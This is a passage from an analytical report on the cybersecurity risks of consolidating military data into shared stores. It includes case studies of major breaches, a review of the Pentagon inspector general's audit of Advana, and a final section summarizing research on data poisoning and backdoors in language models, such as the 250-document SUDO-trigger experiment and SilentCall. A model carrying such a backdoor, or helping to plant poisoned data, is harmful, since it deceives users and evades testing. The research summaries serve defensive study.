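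The model also assumes that an intruder into the store takes everything. If internal barriers limit the intruder to a fifth of the data, and k is still 3, the break-even q rises from 0.67 percent to 3.3 percent. That standard is much easier to meet, which is why access controls inside a shared store matter so much.

Moving the data helps only if the force then closes the silos. While both copies exist, as they do for the Pentagon's financial records, the force bears the risks of both. In the example, it would lose 2 a year from the silos and at least 1 from the store, which is worse than either arrangement alone.

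### The number of users

The discussion so far has assumed that the thief is an outsider. If each authorized user has a probability r of stealing data in a given year, and the store has n users who act independently, the chance that at least one steals data that year is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 1 in 100,000, a store with 1,000 users has about a 1 percent chance of an insider theft each year. A store with 100,000 users, roughly as many as Advana has, has about a 63 percent chance.

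A hundred silos with 1,000 users each have the same 100,000 users as one shared store, and the same 63 percent chance that somebody steals something. But a thief in a silo can reach only that silo, so the expected loss from insiders is about 1 a year. If every user of the shared store can read all of it, the expected loss is 63, even with k at 1. Defenses against outsiders alone cannot bring q down to 1 percent in such a store, because the theft rate would have to be below 1 in 10 million users a year.

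Real shared stores do not let everyone read everything, and a central security team may notice a mass download that a small unit would miss. But the same formula applies to stolen passwords, and r is probably much higher for falling for a fake login page than for deciding to become a spy.

### The case for fewer networks

Every separate network needs people to install patches, read logs and delete the accounts of staff who have left, and intruders look for the network where this work has fallen behind. If someone tries a stolen password once on each of 17 networks within an hour, each network's staff see a single failed login, which happens every day, while an analyst with all the logs in one place sees the same password fail 17 times. Consolidation also gives an organization a reason to switch off old systems that nobody can patch any longer, which reduces their chance of being breached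 to zero.

When the Pentagon reviewed its defense agencies, which sit outside the military services, it found that each had its own unclassified network, classified network and help desk. Running them took more than 1,000 civilian staff and 600 contracts, and the agencies still could not keep up with good industry practice, MilitarySpot reported. John Sherman, then the department's second-ranking information officer, said the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's shared technology, would take over all of these networks and help desks, according to the U.S. Army's *DOD consolidates IT services to improve efficiency*.

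The department now wants to do the same for its combatant commands, the 11 headquarters that direct American forces by region or function. It plans to merge about 17 of their secret-level networks into one under a program called Mission Network-as-a-Service. Katie Arrington, then the acting chief information officer, told a conference that she could put "a lot more security boundaries on one network," according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. She argues that the barriers between commands are in the wrong places, and that one team can build better ones inside a single network. DefenseScoop's *DISA moving out on Mission Network-as-a-Service effort in 2026* (2026) reports that DISA's deputy director, Chris Barnhurst, wants the merged network to have a standard security baseline. He also said the main difficulty would be keeping each command able to carry out its local missions.

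If Arrington and Barnhurst are right, q will be far below p, and the case for pooling will be strong even if k is large. But pooling brings this gain only once the inner walls exist. Arrington expected to deploy the network in under a year. A related directive gives DISA until the end of fiscal 2028 to move the commands' everyday unclassified and secret systems, which have about 231,000 users at some 200 sites, onto a network it manages (Harper, 2026, *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands*).

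The inner walls also depend on a system that identifies each user. Arrington said a user's identity card would become the "key to anything," MeriTalk reported. In November 2026, DISA was still looking for a company to build a prototype of the department-wide identity system (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). The agency called such a system the "critical first layer" of its zero-trust design. An intruder who took control of it could pose as any user, so the identity system may affect q more than anything else does.

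### Software monocultures

The best-known argument against putting everyone on the same technology is about software, not data. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), written by seven security specialists, warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture in which nearly all computers had the same flaws. A self-spreading program could exploit those flaws on one machine after another. The paper argued that backup computers protect against random faults, but not against an attack that also works on the backups. It proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

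Their report also contains an argument for consolidation. A society can easily identify a unique and valuable target, such as a military computer, and concentrate its defenders around it. They were more worried about the millions of ordinary machines that nobody was guarding. A shared military store is the kind of target they thought people could protect, given enough staff and training.

Schneier, one of the seven, later changed his emphasis. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates, which was why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought one system set up by experts was far safer than two set up by people who knew each less well. Using two or three products adds little diversity and gives attackers more products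 to find flaws in.

Schneier's point about expertise supports merging the command networks, but his point about settings counts against it. Seventeen networks that all run Windows still have different administrators, firewalls and practices, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. A standard baseline removes many of those differences, including both good and bad settings. This makes the average network safer, but any mistake left in the baseline affects every network.

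Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, suggest a way to keep most of both advantages. An organization can run one product everywhere and have software automatically vary each copy, for example by scrambling where a program keeps things in memory, so that an attack written for one copy fails on the next. Microsoft announced in 2006 that it would add this kind of scrambling to Windows Vista, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Coffman and Gearhart (2019) caution that it is hard to measure how much such diversity helps. Varying the copies also doesn't protect against a stolen administrator password, which works on all of them.

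### Breach rates in practice

Surveys for companies that sell security products disagree about whether using the cloud reduces the risk from breaches. TechTarget's *Public Cloud Adoption Rises, But Health Security Concerns Remain* reported that a survey for Barracuda Networks found fewer breaches among organizations that kept all their applications in the public cloud. HealthExec's *Study* reported that another survey, which the cloud security firm Netskope paid for, found that using cloud services could triple the risk of a very expensive breach.

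Academic studies mostly find that newer and more centrally run systems are safer. The most relevant, Pang and Tanriverdi's *Strategic Roles of IT Modernization and Cloud Migration in Reducing Cybersecurity Risks* (2017), found that American federal agencies with more old systems had more security incidents, contrary to the idea that obsolete technology is safer because attackers cannot understand it. Agencies that spent one percentage point more of their technology budget on modernization had 5.6 percent fewer incidents, and those that moved old systems to the cloud also had fewer. Menon, Jung and Ngac's *Unraveling the Impact of Cloud Adoption on Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare* (2024) reached a similar preliminary result for hospitals between 2011 and 2017.

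*Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2020) examined 504 American universities and found fewer breaches where one central office made the technology decisions. The benefit was largest at universities with a wide mix of systems. This is good evidence for setting rules centrally but not for storing data centrally, because a university or a defense ministry can set one policy on patches and passwords and still leave each department's data where it is.

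These are correlations, and well-managed organizations may both modernize early and suffer fewer breaches. The studies also count incidents, so a lost laptop and the theft of an entire database might each count as one. The counts therefore help show whether q is lower than p but provide very little evidence about k. Few of the organizations studied hold anything that a foreign intelligence service would spend years trying to steal.

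### Measuring p, q and k

Even N depends on what counts as a silo. The Pentagon's global network consists of networks built by 44 components, according to ALSA (2022), a military publication, while Advana alone has hundreds of source systems. Once a force has defined a silo, it can estimate p by having testers attack a random sample of them. Reported breaches are a poor substitute because breaches of unmonitored silos go unreported. For the same reason, a force that moves to central logging may record more breaches even as its security improves.

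A force cannot estimate q from experience. If a store goes five years without a breach, q could still be as high as 45 percent at 95 percent confidence, and it would take about 300 years without a breach to show that q is below 1 percent. Officials would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how often testers get in, how much data the testers reach before anyone notices, and how much data ordinary and administrator accounts can each open. They would also need to know how much software and how many passwords the remaining silos share. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law has noted that there is no agreed threshold for when an organization has a monoculture.

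The hardest number to find is k. Geer and colleagues cite a median cost of $77,200 for a breach at one company and $999,500 for an incident that affects several, but that difference mostly reflects the number of victims and the disruption to their business. A force could instead give one team of analysts the contents of several silos separately and another team the same files together, then compare which secrets each team works out. The result would apply only to those files, and it would go out of date because the AI tools that help a commander connect scattered records would also help anyone who stole the records.

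## What thefts from shared and scattered stores show

Investigators have traced several past thefts closely enough to explain how one mistake led to a large loss and which barrier might have prevented it, but we cannot reliably estimate p, q or k from past thefts. The cases here involve outsiders and accidents, unlike the leaks by Manning, Snowden and Teixeira.

### The personnel office's background files

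The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human resources agency. In 2014 it also held background investigations on millions of people who had applied for security clearances. Applicants have to tell investigators about their debts, drug use and mental health treatment, so the files would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to recruit or blackmail.

The House Oversight Committee investigated the theft of these files for a year and concluded in *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) that OPM could have prevented it. According to the committee's timeline, as summarized by the security news site Krebs on Security (2016), a government response team warned OPM in March 2014 that somebody was copying data out of its network. OPM's staff decided to watch the intruder to learn more. While they watched, a second intruder logged in on May 7 with the credentials of KeyPoint,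 a background-check contractor, and installed a back door. OPM removed the first intruder on May 27 and believed its network was clean.

The second intruder copied the background files in July and August, 4.2 million personnel records in December, and fingerprints the following March. OPM found the first sign of this on April 15, 2015, more than 11 months after the login. The background files covered 21.5 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, 1.8 million of them had not applied for a background check themselves, and most of these were applicants' spouses or partners. US officials called China the leading suspect, and China rejected the accusation.

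The breach began with a stolen password, but the loss was so large because OPM kept old files where the intruder could reach them with that password. The stolen files included applications going back to 2000. At a hearing, *OPM Data Breach* (2015), committee chairman Jason Chaffetz asked why the forms of people no longer under investigation were on the network. If OPM had moved closed cases to a separate archive, the intruder would have found mainly open ones.

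The committee found that requiring a second proof of identity at remote login, which OPM did not do until early 2015, would have stopped the intruder from coming back. Encryption probably would not have helped, because the intruders had stolen privileged accounts that could decrypt the data, according to testimony by OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta. OPM's inspector general had recommended that she consider shutting down 11 of the agency's 47 systems because they lacked valid security authorizations. Archuleta replied that retirees would then go unpaid and new clearances would stop.

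The theft also shows how a nearly complete collection can reveal things that are not in it. The CIA did its own background checks and kept its officers' files out of OPM, which kept them safe from the theft. But a foreign service could still compare the American diplomats at an embassy with the stolen files and look closely at anyone who was missing. Krebs on Security cites a *Washington Post* report that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from Beijing for this reason. *Cyber Aware Case Study*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying there is "no fixing it" until the people in the files grow too old to matter.

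### The database that stayed separate

The loss could have been worse. A law passed after the September 11 attacks required the government to merge its clearance records into one system, but in 2010 intelligence officials refused to include theirs. Their database, Scattered Castles, lists people with access to compartmented intelligence. In *Breach of Trust, OPM, and the Intelligence Community*, Wittes (2015) quotes the Government Accountability Office's account of their reasons. One official feared that even the unclassified parts of the database could compromise security if combined, and others expected a merged system to attract more hackers.

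After the breach, an official said there was no connection between the hack and Scattered Castles. The case for keeping the systems separate is less clear than that statement suggests, because the agencies had already begun to soften their position. The Daily Beast's *Spies Warned Feds About OPM Mega-Hack Danger* describes a 2014 intelligence report on plans to load OPM's clearance records into Scattered Castles. Officials would not say whether the two systems were physically linked. Copying records into a more secret system does not break the rule against writing information down to a lower level, but a two-way network connection could still give an intruder a path between the systems.

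Wittes draws a different lesson, that an agency with its own data silo has little reason to worry about the security of another's. The intelligence agencies kept their own files out of OPM's system because they knew it was weak, but they left everybody else's files there. If the agencies had been forced to share one database, they might have insisted on better security for it, though they might also have lost everything in it.

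### South Korea's war plans

South Korea's Defense Integrated Data Center hosts computer systems for the country's armed forces. The military keeps its internal network physically separate from the internet (an "air gap"), but hackers crossed that gap in September 2016.

The hackers first compromised a South Korean security company's software, which the military ran on its computers, Business Insider reported. The military's internal network was supposed to have no outside connection, but someone had left a connector in place after maintenance work. The hackers got in through a single computer plugged into both that network and an outside one.

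Most of the public details come from Rhee Cheol-hee, a ruling-party lawmaker on parliament's defense committee, who cited defense officials a year later. According to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea stole classified data*, Rhee said the hackers took 235 gigabytes of military documents. The documents included Operational Plan 5015, the joint plan with the United States for all-out war, which reportedly covers attacks on the North Korean leadership. They also included contingency plans for South Korea's special forces and information about important military sites and power plants.

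The defense ministry had blamed North Korea in May 2017 without saying what was stolen. A spokesman declined to confirm Rhee's account, according to SecurityWeek's *North Korea Hacked Seoul's War Plans*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)* lists the theft of more than 200 gigabytes as officially confirmed that October. North Korea denied involvement.

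Rhee also said that the ministry still did not know what was in 182 of the 235 gigabytes. This uncertainty may have done as much damage as the loss of any one plan. A force that knows which documents an enemy has can rewrite only those. Otherwise, it has to choose between rewriting everything the intruder might have reached and going to war with plans the enemy may have read. A complete catalog and a protected log of file transfers would have helped officials work out what was taken. Supporters of pooling plausibly argue that a shared store makes both easier to keep, but officials could not reconstruct this loss even though the data was in an integrated center.

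The air gap seems to have been the main barrier. Public accounts do not describe a second barrier between the internal network and the war plans. Keeping the plans in a separate store with its own access list might have made exercises less convenient for the allies, but the hackers would have had to break into that store too.

### One key to Microsoft's email

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China read email from 22 organizations that used Microsoft's Exchange Online and from 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, and the American ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, wrote the most detailed public study of an attack on a cloud's control plane, *Review of the Summer 2023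 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

Each organization had its own mailboxes and administrators, but all of them relied on Microsoft to check who was logging in. When a user logs in, the identity system issues a token, a small file that works like a pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail system lets in anyone whose token has a valid signature. The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, so they could make their own valid tokens without knowing anybody's password.

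Two further mistakes made the stolen key far more powerful than it should have been:

- Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced keys for its consumer accounts by hand, and after this work led to a major outage in 2021, it stopped replacing them. No automatic alert told its staff how old the keys were.
- The key was for consumer email and should not have opened the accounts of governments or companies. But Microsoft had begun publishing both kinds of key in one list without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart, so its business email accepted consumer signatures.

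As a result, the hackers could open almost any Exchange Online account in the world. They read the mail of only 22 organizations, apparently by choice, since they wanted information about American policy toward China. Hackers with other aims could have taken far more, so the number of stolen emails understates how much the breach exposed.

Microsoft learned of the break-ins from security staff at the State Department, who had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi," that searched a log of mailbox activity for unusual access. They could see that log only because the department paid for a premium license. The alert had given false alarms before, but they investigated anyway and called Microsoft on June 16, about a month after the first known break-in. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key. It announced a likely answer that September and soon realized it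 had no evidence for it, but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

The board concluded that the key would have been useless in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, and that no government department or company would have been affected if the business system had rejected consumer signatures. It also found that other large cloud companies already had controls that Microsoft lacked. This weakens the argument that big providers defend data better because they can afford to, since Microsoft had the money. Its reason for leaving the keys alone can also arise on any shared platform, because engineers have a strong incentive to put off maintenance when one error can cut off a huge number of customers.

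The recovery, however, showed an advantage of central control. Microsoft canceled the key on June 24, eight days after the State Department's call, and the hackers almost immediately went back to sending phishing emails to the same victims. Microsoft could also search its records for victims who did not know that anyone was reading their mail. If 22 organizations had run separate mail systems, the hackers would have needed a way into each, but each organization would also have had to find and remove them on its own.

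### A permission set to "everyone"

A shared store can expose its contents even when no one attacks it. The Homeland Security Information Network is a portal that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to share sensitive unclassified information with other agencies and private companies. Only approved users are supposed to see its intelligence section.

An internal DHS inquiry found that a developer's coding error had opened the section to users without that approval. Paubox, an email security company, reports that the error set access to "everyone," meaning all of the portal's tens of thousands of users. *Sensitive Intel Exposed* (Alger, 2025) reports that the exposure lasted from March to May 2023, but that the public learned about it only after the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, obtained the memo and *WIRED* reported on it.

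Unapproved users opened 439 of the intelligence office's reports 1,525 times. Briefly's *Sensitive Intel Exposed*, a summary of the *WIRED* article, attributes 518 of those views to people in the private sector and 46 to people who were not American citizens. These were registered users reading a few reports each, so the harm may well have been small. DHS could count the views, while South Korea's ministry could not give a similar account of its missing gigabytes. But the inquiry did not assess the effect on the other agencies that used the portal, although Paubox reports that material from the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center was also exposed.

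On the portal, the coding error exposed several agencies' reports to outsiders, whereas in one agency's silo it would have exposed only that agency's reports, and only to its own staff. A second check on each document, comparing its label with the reader's approvals, would probably have contained the mistake even with the section itself left open. Automatic tests that log in as an unapproved user after every software change would have shortened the exposure from two months to perhaps a day.

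The portal had another security problem in 2026, when an intruder got in. teiss reported that DHS had confirmed a "cyber incident" in an unclassified legacy system for sharing information. The department had isolated the affected systems and saw no sign that the intruder had reached classified networks. It did not disclose how much data the intruder had seen.

### The reported theft in Tianjin

China's National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin runs large calculations for universities, companies and weapons designers that have little reason to buy their own supercomputer. It has more than 6,000 clients, according to Yee's CNN report, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*. In February 2026 a seller calling itself FlamingChina offered for sale what it said were 10 petabytes of the center's data. If the claim is true, this is one of the largest known thefts of military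 data, but the Chinese authorities have not confirmed it.

Outside experts have seen only samples. Marc Hofer, a security researcher who writes the blog NetAskari, examined a few gigabytes and thought they were genuine (his first account is *China's massive data leak of military secrets*). The samples included radar data, screenshots of internal directories, and a 2025 test report on a bunker-busting weapon, marked to stay secret for ten years. The report's simulated targets included an aircraft carrier and a HIMARS rocket launcher, a type Taiwan has bought. Dakota Cary, who studies China for the security company SentinelOne, told CNN that the samples were "exactly what I would expect to see" from the center.

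All the information about the scale and method of the theft comes from the seller. In *NSCC hack*, published in NetAskari, Hofer describes an online conversation with someone who claimed to be the hacker. This person said they had entered through a compromised remote-access server and spent six months copying data out through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that also stored the stolen data. Hofer saw screenshots of storage that roughly matched the claimed amount, but he advised readers to be skeptical, and CNN could not verify the account.

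Copying 10 petabytes in six months would mean moving an average of more than 600 megabytes per second. Hofer thought somebody would probably notice and suspected help from an insider. Cary considered it feasible to hide the traffic by splitting it among many servers. It could also help that a supercomputing center regularly sends out large files. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) quotes another researcher's estimate that even the cheapest commercial storage for that much data would cost about $43,000 a month. Storing it on a botnet would avoid that cost but would be an unusual choice for such valuable data.

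The samples amount to less than a millionth of the advertised data. They make it likely that somebody reached files inside the center, but Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach* points out that screenshots and credentials do not prove that 10 petabytes were stolen, or that one entry point led to every client's files. The second claim matters most for pooling. If the center kept its clients' files properly separated, the intruder may have robbed only a few clients and exaggerated. Without that separation, a university's weak password could have exposed a missile designer's work.

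### Thefts from scattered stores

Storing data in separate places did not protect the US Navy's plans for a new submarine weapon. In January and February 2018, Chinese government hackers broke into a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island, American officials told *The Washington Post*. The hackers took 614 gigabytes of data, including sensor data, information about submarines' cryptographic systems, a Navy library on electronic warfare, and material on Sea Dragon, a secret project linked to a supersonic anti-ship missile.

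All of this was on the contractor's unclassified network. The officials told the newspaper that the material, taken together, could be considered classified. The aggregation problem therefore arose inside a single company, without any central platform. A scattered system can contain many accidental collections like this one, and a security officer may not know they exist. Centralizing might have helped here. If contractors had to work on such files inside a well-guarded government system and could not keep copies, the hackers would have had to break into that system.

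In a similar Australian case, a defense subcontractor with about 50 employees held data on several countries' aircraft programs but had weak security. In 2016 an intruder spent months in its network after entering through an internet-facing server. An official of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, later told a conference in Sydney that one person managed the company's computers, some services still had default passwords, and every server had the same administrator password. The intruder took about 30 gigabytes, including restricted technical data on the F-35 fighter and the P-8 patrol aircraft.

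The most serious recent case involved Army National Guard networks, which are both scattered and shared because each state has its own but they exchange data. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, was inside one state's network from March to December 2024. NBC News reported this in July 2025 from a DHS memo, which did not name the state. The hackers collected that network's traffic with its counterparts in every other state and at least four territories, along with administrator credentials and network diagrams. The memo warned that the stolen material could help the group break into those other networks.

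Whether it did so is not public. Because the states' networks were separate, the other 49 had a chance to change their passwords and look for intruders before the damage spread, an advantage over a single network with one set of administrators. But that protection depended on someone doing the work separately in each state. In some states the Guard also works closely with fusion centers, offices where police and federal agencies share intelligence about threats, so a scattered military network had become a possible route into the network those agencies share.

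### The cases side by side

| Case | How it began | Time unseen | What was exposed | Barrier that might have limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, 2014–15 | Contractor's stolen login | 11 months | Background files on 21.5 million people | Separate archive for closed files |
| South Korea, 2016 | Infected software and a forgotten connector | Unclear | 235 GB, including war plans | Separate store for the plans |
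| Microsoft, 2023 | Stolen signing key | About a month | Email of 22 organizations; nearly any account reachable | Check that rejects consumer keys for business email |
| DHS portal, 2023 | Coding error | Two months | 439 intelligence reports opened | Permission check on each document |
| Tianjin, reported 2026 | Remote-access server, says the seller | Six months, says the seller | Samples of a few GB; 10 petabytes claimed | Separation between clients |
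| US Navy contractor, 2018 | Unclear | Unclear | 614 GB on undersea warfare | Keeping the files on a government system |
| Australian contractor, 2016 | Server facing the internet | About four months | 30 GB on military aircraft | Different password on each server |
| National Guard, 2024 | Unclear | Nine months | One state's network, and credentials for others | Separate credentials and closer monitoring of links |

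Volume is a poor guide to harm. The Navy contractor lost more than twice as much data as South Korea's central store, and the DHS reports would fit on a memory stick. The thefts from shared stores stand out for their breadth. The Navy theft badly damaged one area of warfare, while the OPM files described people in nearly every part of the government, and the Microsoft key could open the mail of unrelated organizations. This supports the concern that pooling data raises the worst possible loss. But scattered data is also vulnerable, since both contractors lost secrets that their governments had tried hard to protect.

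Intruders got into shared and scattered stores in much the same ways, and outside companies were often involved. OPM's intruder used a contractor's login, the South Korean attack began with a software supplier, and the Navy and Australian thefts took place at contractors. Pooling data leaves most of those companies connected. It also adds new ones, because the firms that build and run a shared platform need access to it.

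In every confirmed shared-store case, an internal control could probably have reduced the loss without ending the sharing. OPM could have archived old files and kept its database, and Microsoft could have told two kinds of key apart while still hosting email. This is the best evidence that access controls can make up for some of the protection that pooling removes, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. An investigator who knows the intruder's route can nearly always name a control that would have blocked it, while the designers had to guess which of hundreds of possible controls would matter.

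How quickly an intrusion was discovered depended more on whether anyone was looking for it than on where the data was stored. State Department staff found the Microsoft intrusion within about a month because they had bought the log that recorded it and written a rule to search that log. OPM had been warned, knew of one intruder and had outside help, but it still missed a second intruder for most of a year.

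### Which thefts become public

The table cannot show which kind of store suffers more thefts. Suppose spies carry out 200 small thefts from silos and two large thefts from shared stores. If 2 percent of the small thefts and half of the large ones become public, newspapers will report four small thefts and one large one. Small thefts will then seem four times as common as large ones, when they were actually 100 times as common. Large thefts are also the ones that lead to a congressional inquiry or a review board, so the public knows far more about why shared stores fail than about why a depot's server does.

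Governments sometimes hide large thefts too. South Koreans learned about the theft of the war plans from a lawmaker. China has never acknowledged the Tianjin breach, and the claim is public only because somebody wanted to sell the data. Spies, by contrast, have no reason to publicize a theft. The Congressional Research Service noted that OPM's files had not turned up on criminal markets, which was one reason to suspect espionage.

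Examples of successful defenses are even harder to find, because a military gains nothing by telling an intruder which barrier stopped it. In a rare account of a store that apparently was not breached, an official said Scattered Castles had no connection to the OPM hack but would not discuss how the store was connected. Without a count of the stores that attackers tried and failed to enter, nobody outside government can calculate a breach rate for either design from these cases.

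As of early December 2026, no breach of the Pentagon's Advana or GenAI.mil platforms was publicly known. That is mildly reassuring about Advana, which has been a valuable target for years. But it is little evidence that GenAI.mil is secure, because the platform opened only in December 2025, and an intruder as patient as the one at OPM could have entered in its first weeks and gone unnoticed for most of the time since.

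## How false data enter a shared store and reach the models

The intruders in these thefts copied data, and there are no public reports that they changed any. But someone with access to a store's records may also be able to alter them, and others may be able to alter data before they enter the store. A false record can mislead everyone who relies on the store and corrupt the answers of any AI model that learns from its data or looks things up in it.

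### From a depot's computer to a model

Suppose a clerk at an ammunition depot records 940 artillery shells in stock. The number goes through several stages before a model can use it to predict shortages, and someone could falsify it at any stage.

| Stage | What happens | How someone could falsify the record |
|---|---|---|
| Source system | A clerk types in the count | The clerk lies, or an intruder uses the clerk's account |
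| Interface | The platform collects the record, perhaps through a cloud service, a file transfer or an email | An intruder alters the file on the way or changes the interface's settings |
| Cleaning | Software converts formats and removes duplicates | Someone edits the software so that it changes or drops certain records |
| Labeling | A person or program marks what the record shows, such as "shortage" | Someone attaches wrong labels |
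| Training set or search index | Developers choose which records a model learns from or can look up | Someone adds false files directly |

A source system is probably the easiest place to insert false data, because a large store draws on hundreds of these systems and some have weak defenses. Tampering at a later stage affects more data. A change to the cleaning software, for example, could alter the counts from every depot at once.

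*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. An attacker can sabotage a model that identifies vehicles by labeling enough pictures of tanks as trucks. Banerjee and Aarne consider this relatively easy to detect because the model does badly on ordinary tests.

The most studied kind of subversion is a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which is a word, image or other pattern that the attacker chose. Testers are unlikely to include the trigger by chance, so the model passes their tests.

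An attacker can also plant false documents where a retrieval system will find them, without tampering with the model. Even a sound model may then give users the false answer.

### The audit of Advana

The best public evidence on how a military store handles incoming data is the DoW Inspector General's May 2026 audit of Advana. The auditors focused on 387 of the platform's 437 source systems, leaving out 50 financial ones, which accounting firms check every year. They tested 20 controls from a catalog by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's security standards, and examined three systems closely. The department had allowed Advana to keep following the catalog's 2013 edition, which lacks eight interface-related controls that NIST added in 2020.

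The CDAO had connected 78 of the 387 systems without a data-sharing agreement. These agreements specify what data will pass between two systems, how each side must protect it and who corrects errors. The Global Decision Support System, one of the three that the auditors examined closely, had sent data to Advana for almost three years before it got an agreement in October 2024, three months into the audit. It is not counted among the 78.

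Advana had 29 privileged users who could change interface settings or affect how the platform processed incoming data. The access forms for 26 of them did not properly support that access. Some forms had more than one fault: 23 lacked a required signature, 14 forms for contractors had expired, some as long ago as 2019, and five covered only ordinary access. The auditors did not test whether the contractors still needed their access, so some of these cases may be only paperwork errors. Ordinary accounts closed after 180 days without use, but nobody periodically reviewed the active ones, so people who had changed jobs could keep their access by logging in occasionally.

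Advana had no platform-wide validation checks on incoming non-financial data, although the CDAO had set them up for financial data. Such a check might reject a date in the wrong format or a negative number of shells. The CDAO relied on the owners and users of each system to ask for checks or write their own. Users had written checks for all three systems the auditors examined, but the auditors warned that users of other systems might not have. When a transfer went wrong, Advana produced an error message but did not automatically send it to the source system's owner. Owners could sign up for these messages, but the CDAO had not told them that the instructions were in an online help library.

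The auditors rated 15 of the 20 controls effective, including the one that limits users to the information they need. But ten of those only require an organization to have written policies and procedures. The five that failed include most of the controls that might stop or reveal a false record. They cover user accounts, agreements between systems, checks on incoming data, error messages and the handling of information.

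The audit examined the reliability of data. The auditors were not looking for an attack and found none, and they did not check whether the records in Advana or its source systems were true. They concluded that the office had only "limited assurance" that transfers were accurate and complete, so a false record could have entered unnoticed, but there is no evidence that an enemy planted one.

### Why the office resisted the auditors

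The inspector general made 12 recommendations and considers ten of them unresolved. In its written replies, the CDAO agreed with seven of the 12 and rejected four, and the government has redacted the CDAO's answer to the other one. The auditors thought that only two of the seven agreements came with an adequate plan, so the other five remain unresolved.

The office refused to sign agreements for the 78 systems. It said it wanted agreements only for unusual cases, and a sharing policy as close as possible to "any authorized user for any authorized purpose." It also refused to add platform-wide validation checks, arguing that every connection is different and that the user who builds one is responsible for checking its data. Nor would it notify system owners of errors automatically, since the people who manage each connection already get the error messages.

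The auditors also wanted a banner warning users that data might be inaccurate or incomplete. The office rejected this too, saying every major source system contains such data and that Advana's job is to provide tools, not a finished collection of reliable data. It blamed staff shortages and turnover for some of the other problems. It also said the access forms were four years old and that it had since automated the process.

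The office is right that no central team can know what a plausible value looks like in 387 systems that cover everything from health care to aircraft. But a platform can require people who know each system to write validation checks before it is connected, and Advana did not require this.

The office also argued that it could not review everyone who manages interfaces because there were more than 10,000 of them, while NIST's rules seem to be written for a dozen or so. This is more worrying than the missing signatures. These people are ordinary users who write code to bring data in, and an intruder who took over one of their accounts could probably falsify whatever data that user's connections carry.

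Advana's financial side suggests that such problems can be fixed. In DefenseScoop's *Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report* (2026), a senior official confirmed that an accountant's review of the platform's controls for fiscal 2025 was "adverse." Advana received a clean opinion the following September, while the department was under heavy pressure to pass its financial audit. The other 387 systems face no similar deadline.

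### The 250-document experiment

The danger of these gaps depends partly on how many false records an attacker needs. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of a model's training data, which would make a larger collection harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

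The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They normally used about 20 tokens, or fragments of words, for every parameter, so the largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. They also trained the two smallest sizes with half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, making 72 models in all.

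Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input and normal text otherwise.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data, or about one token in 620,000.

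The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. The backdoor made a model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean examples as when there were 1,000. This result is probably more relevant to armed forces, which mostly buy finished models and may fine-tune them on their own data.

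A likely reason is that clean data doesn't contain the trigger. A million accurate supply reports can correct a model's false estimate of how many shells a depot usually holds, but not what 250 documents teach it about a word that appears nowhere else.

The experiment tested a simple and fairly harmless behavior, producing gibberish, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then trained the model further on clean text only, which slowly weakened the backdoor. Training on clean data after the poisoned data can therefore help, even though mixing more clean data in with the poisoned data does not.

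### Harder attacks need more poison

Later experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but some attacks need far more than 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a backdoor into a model that uses software tools. None worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half of the data. Attempts commonly succeeded once there were about 1,000.

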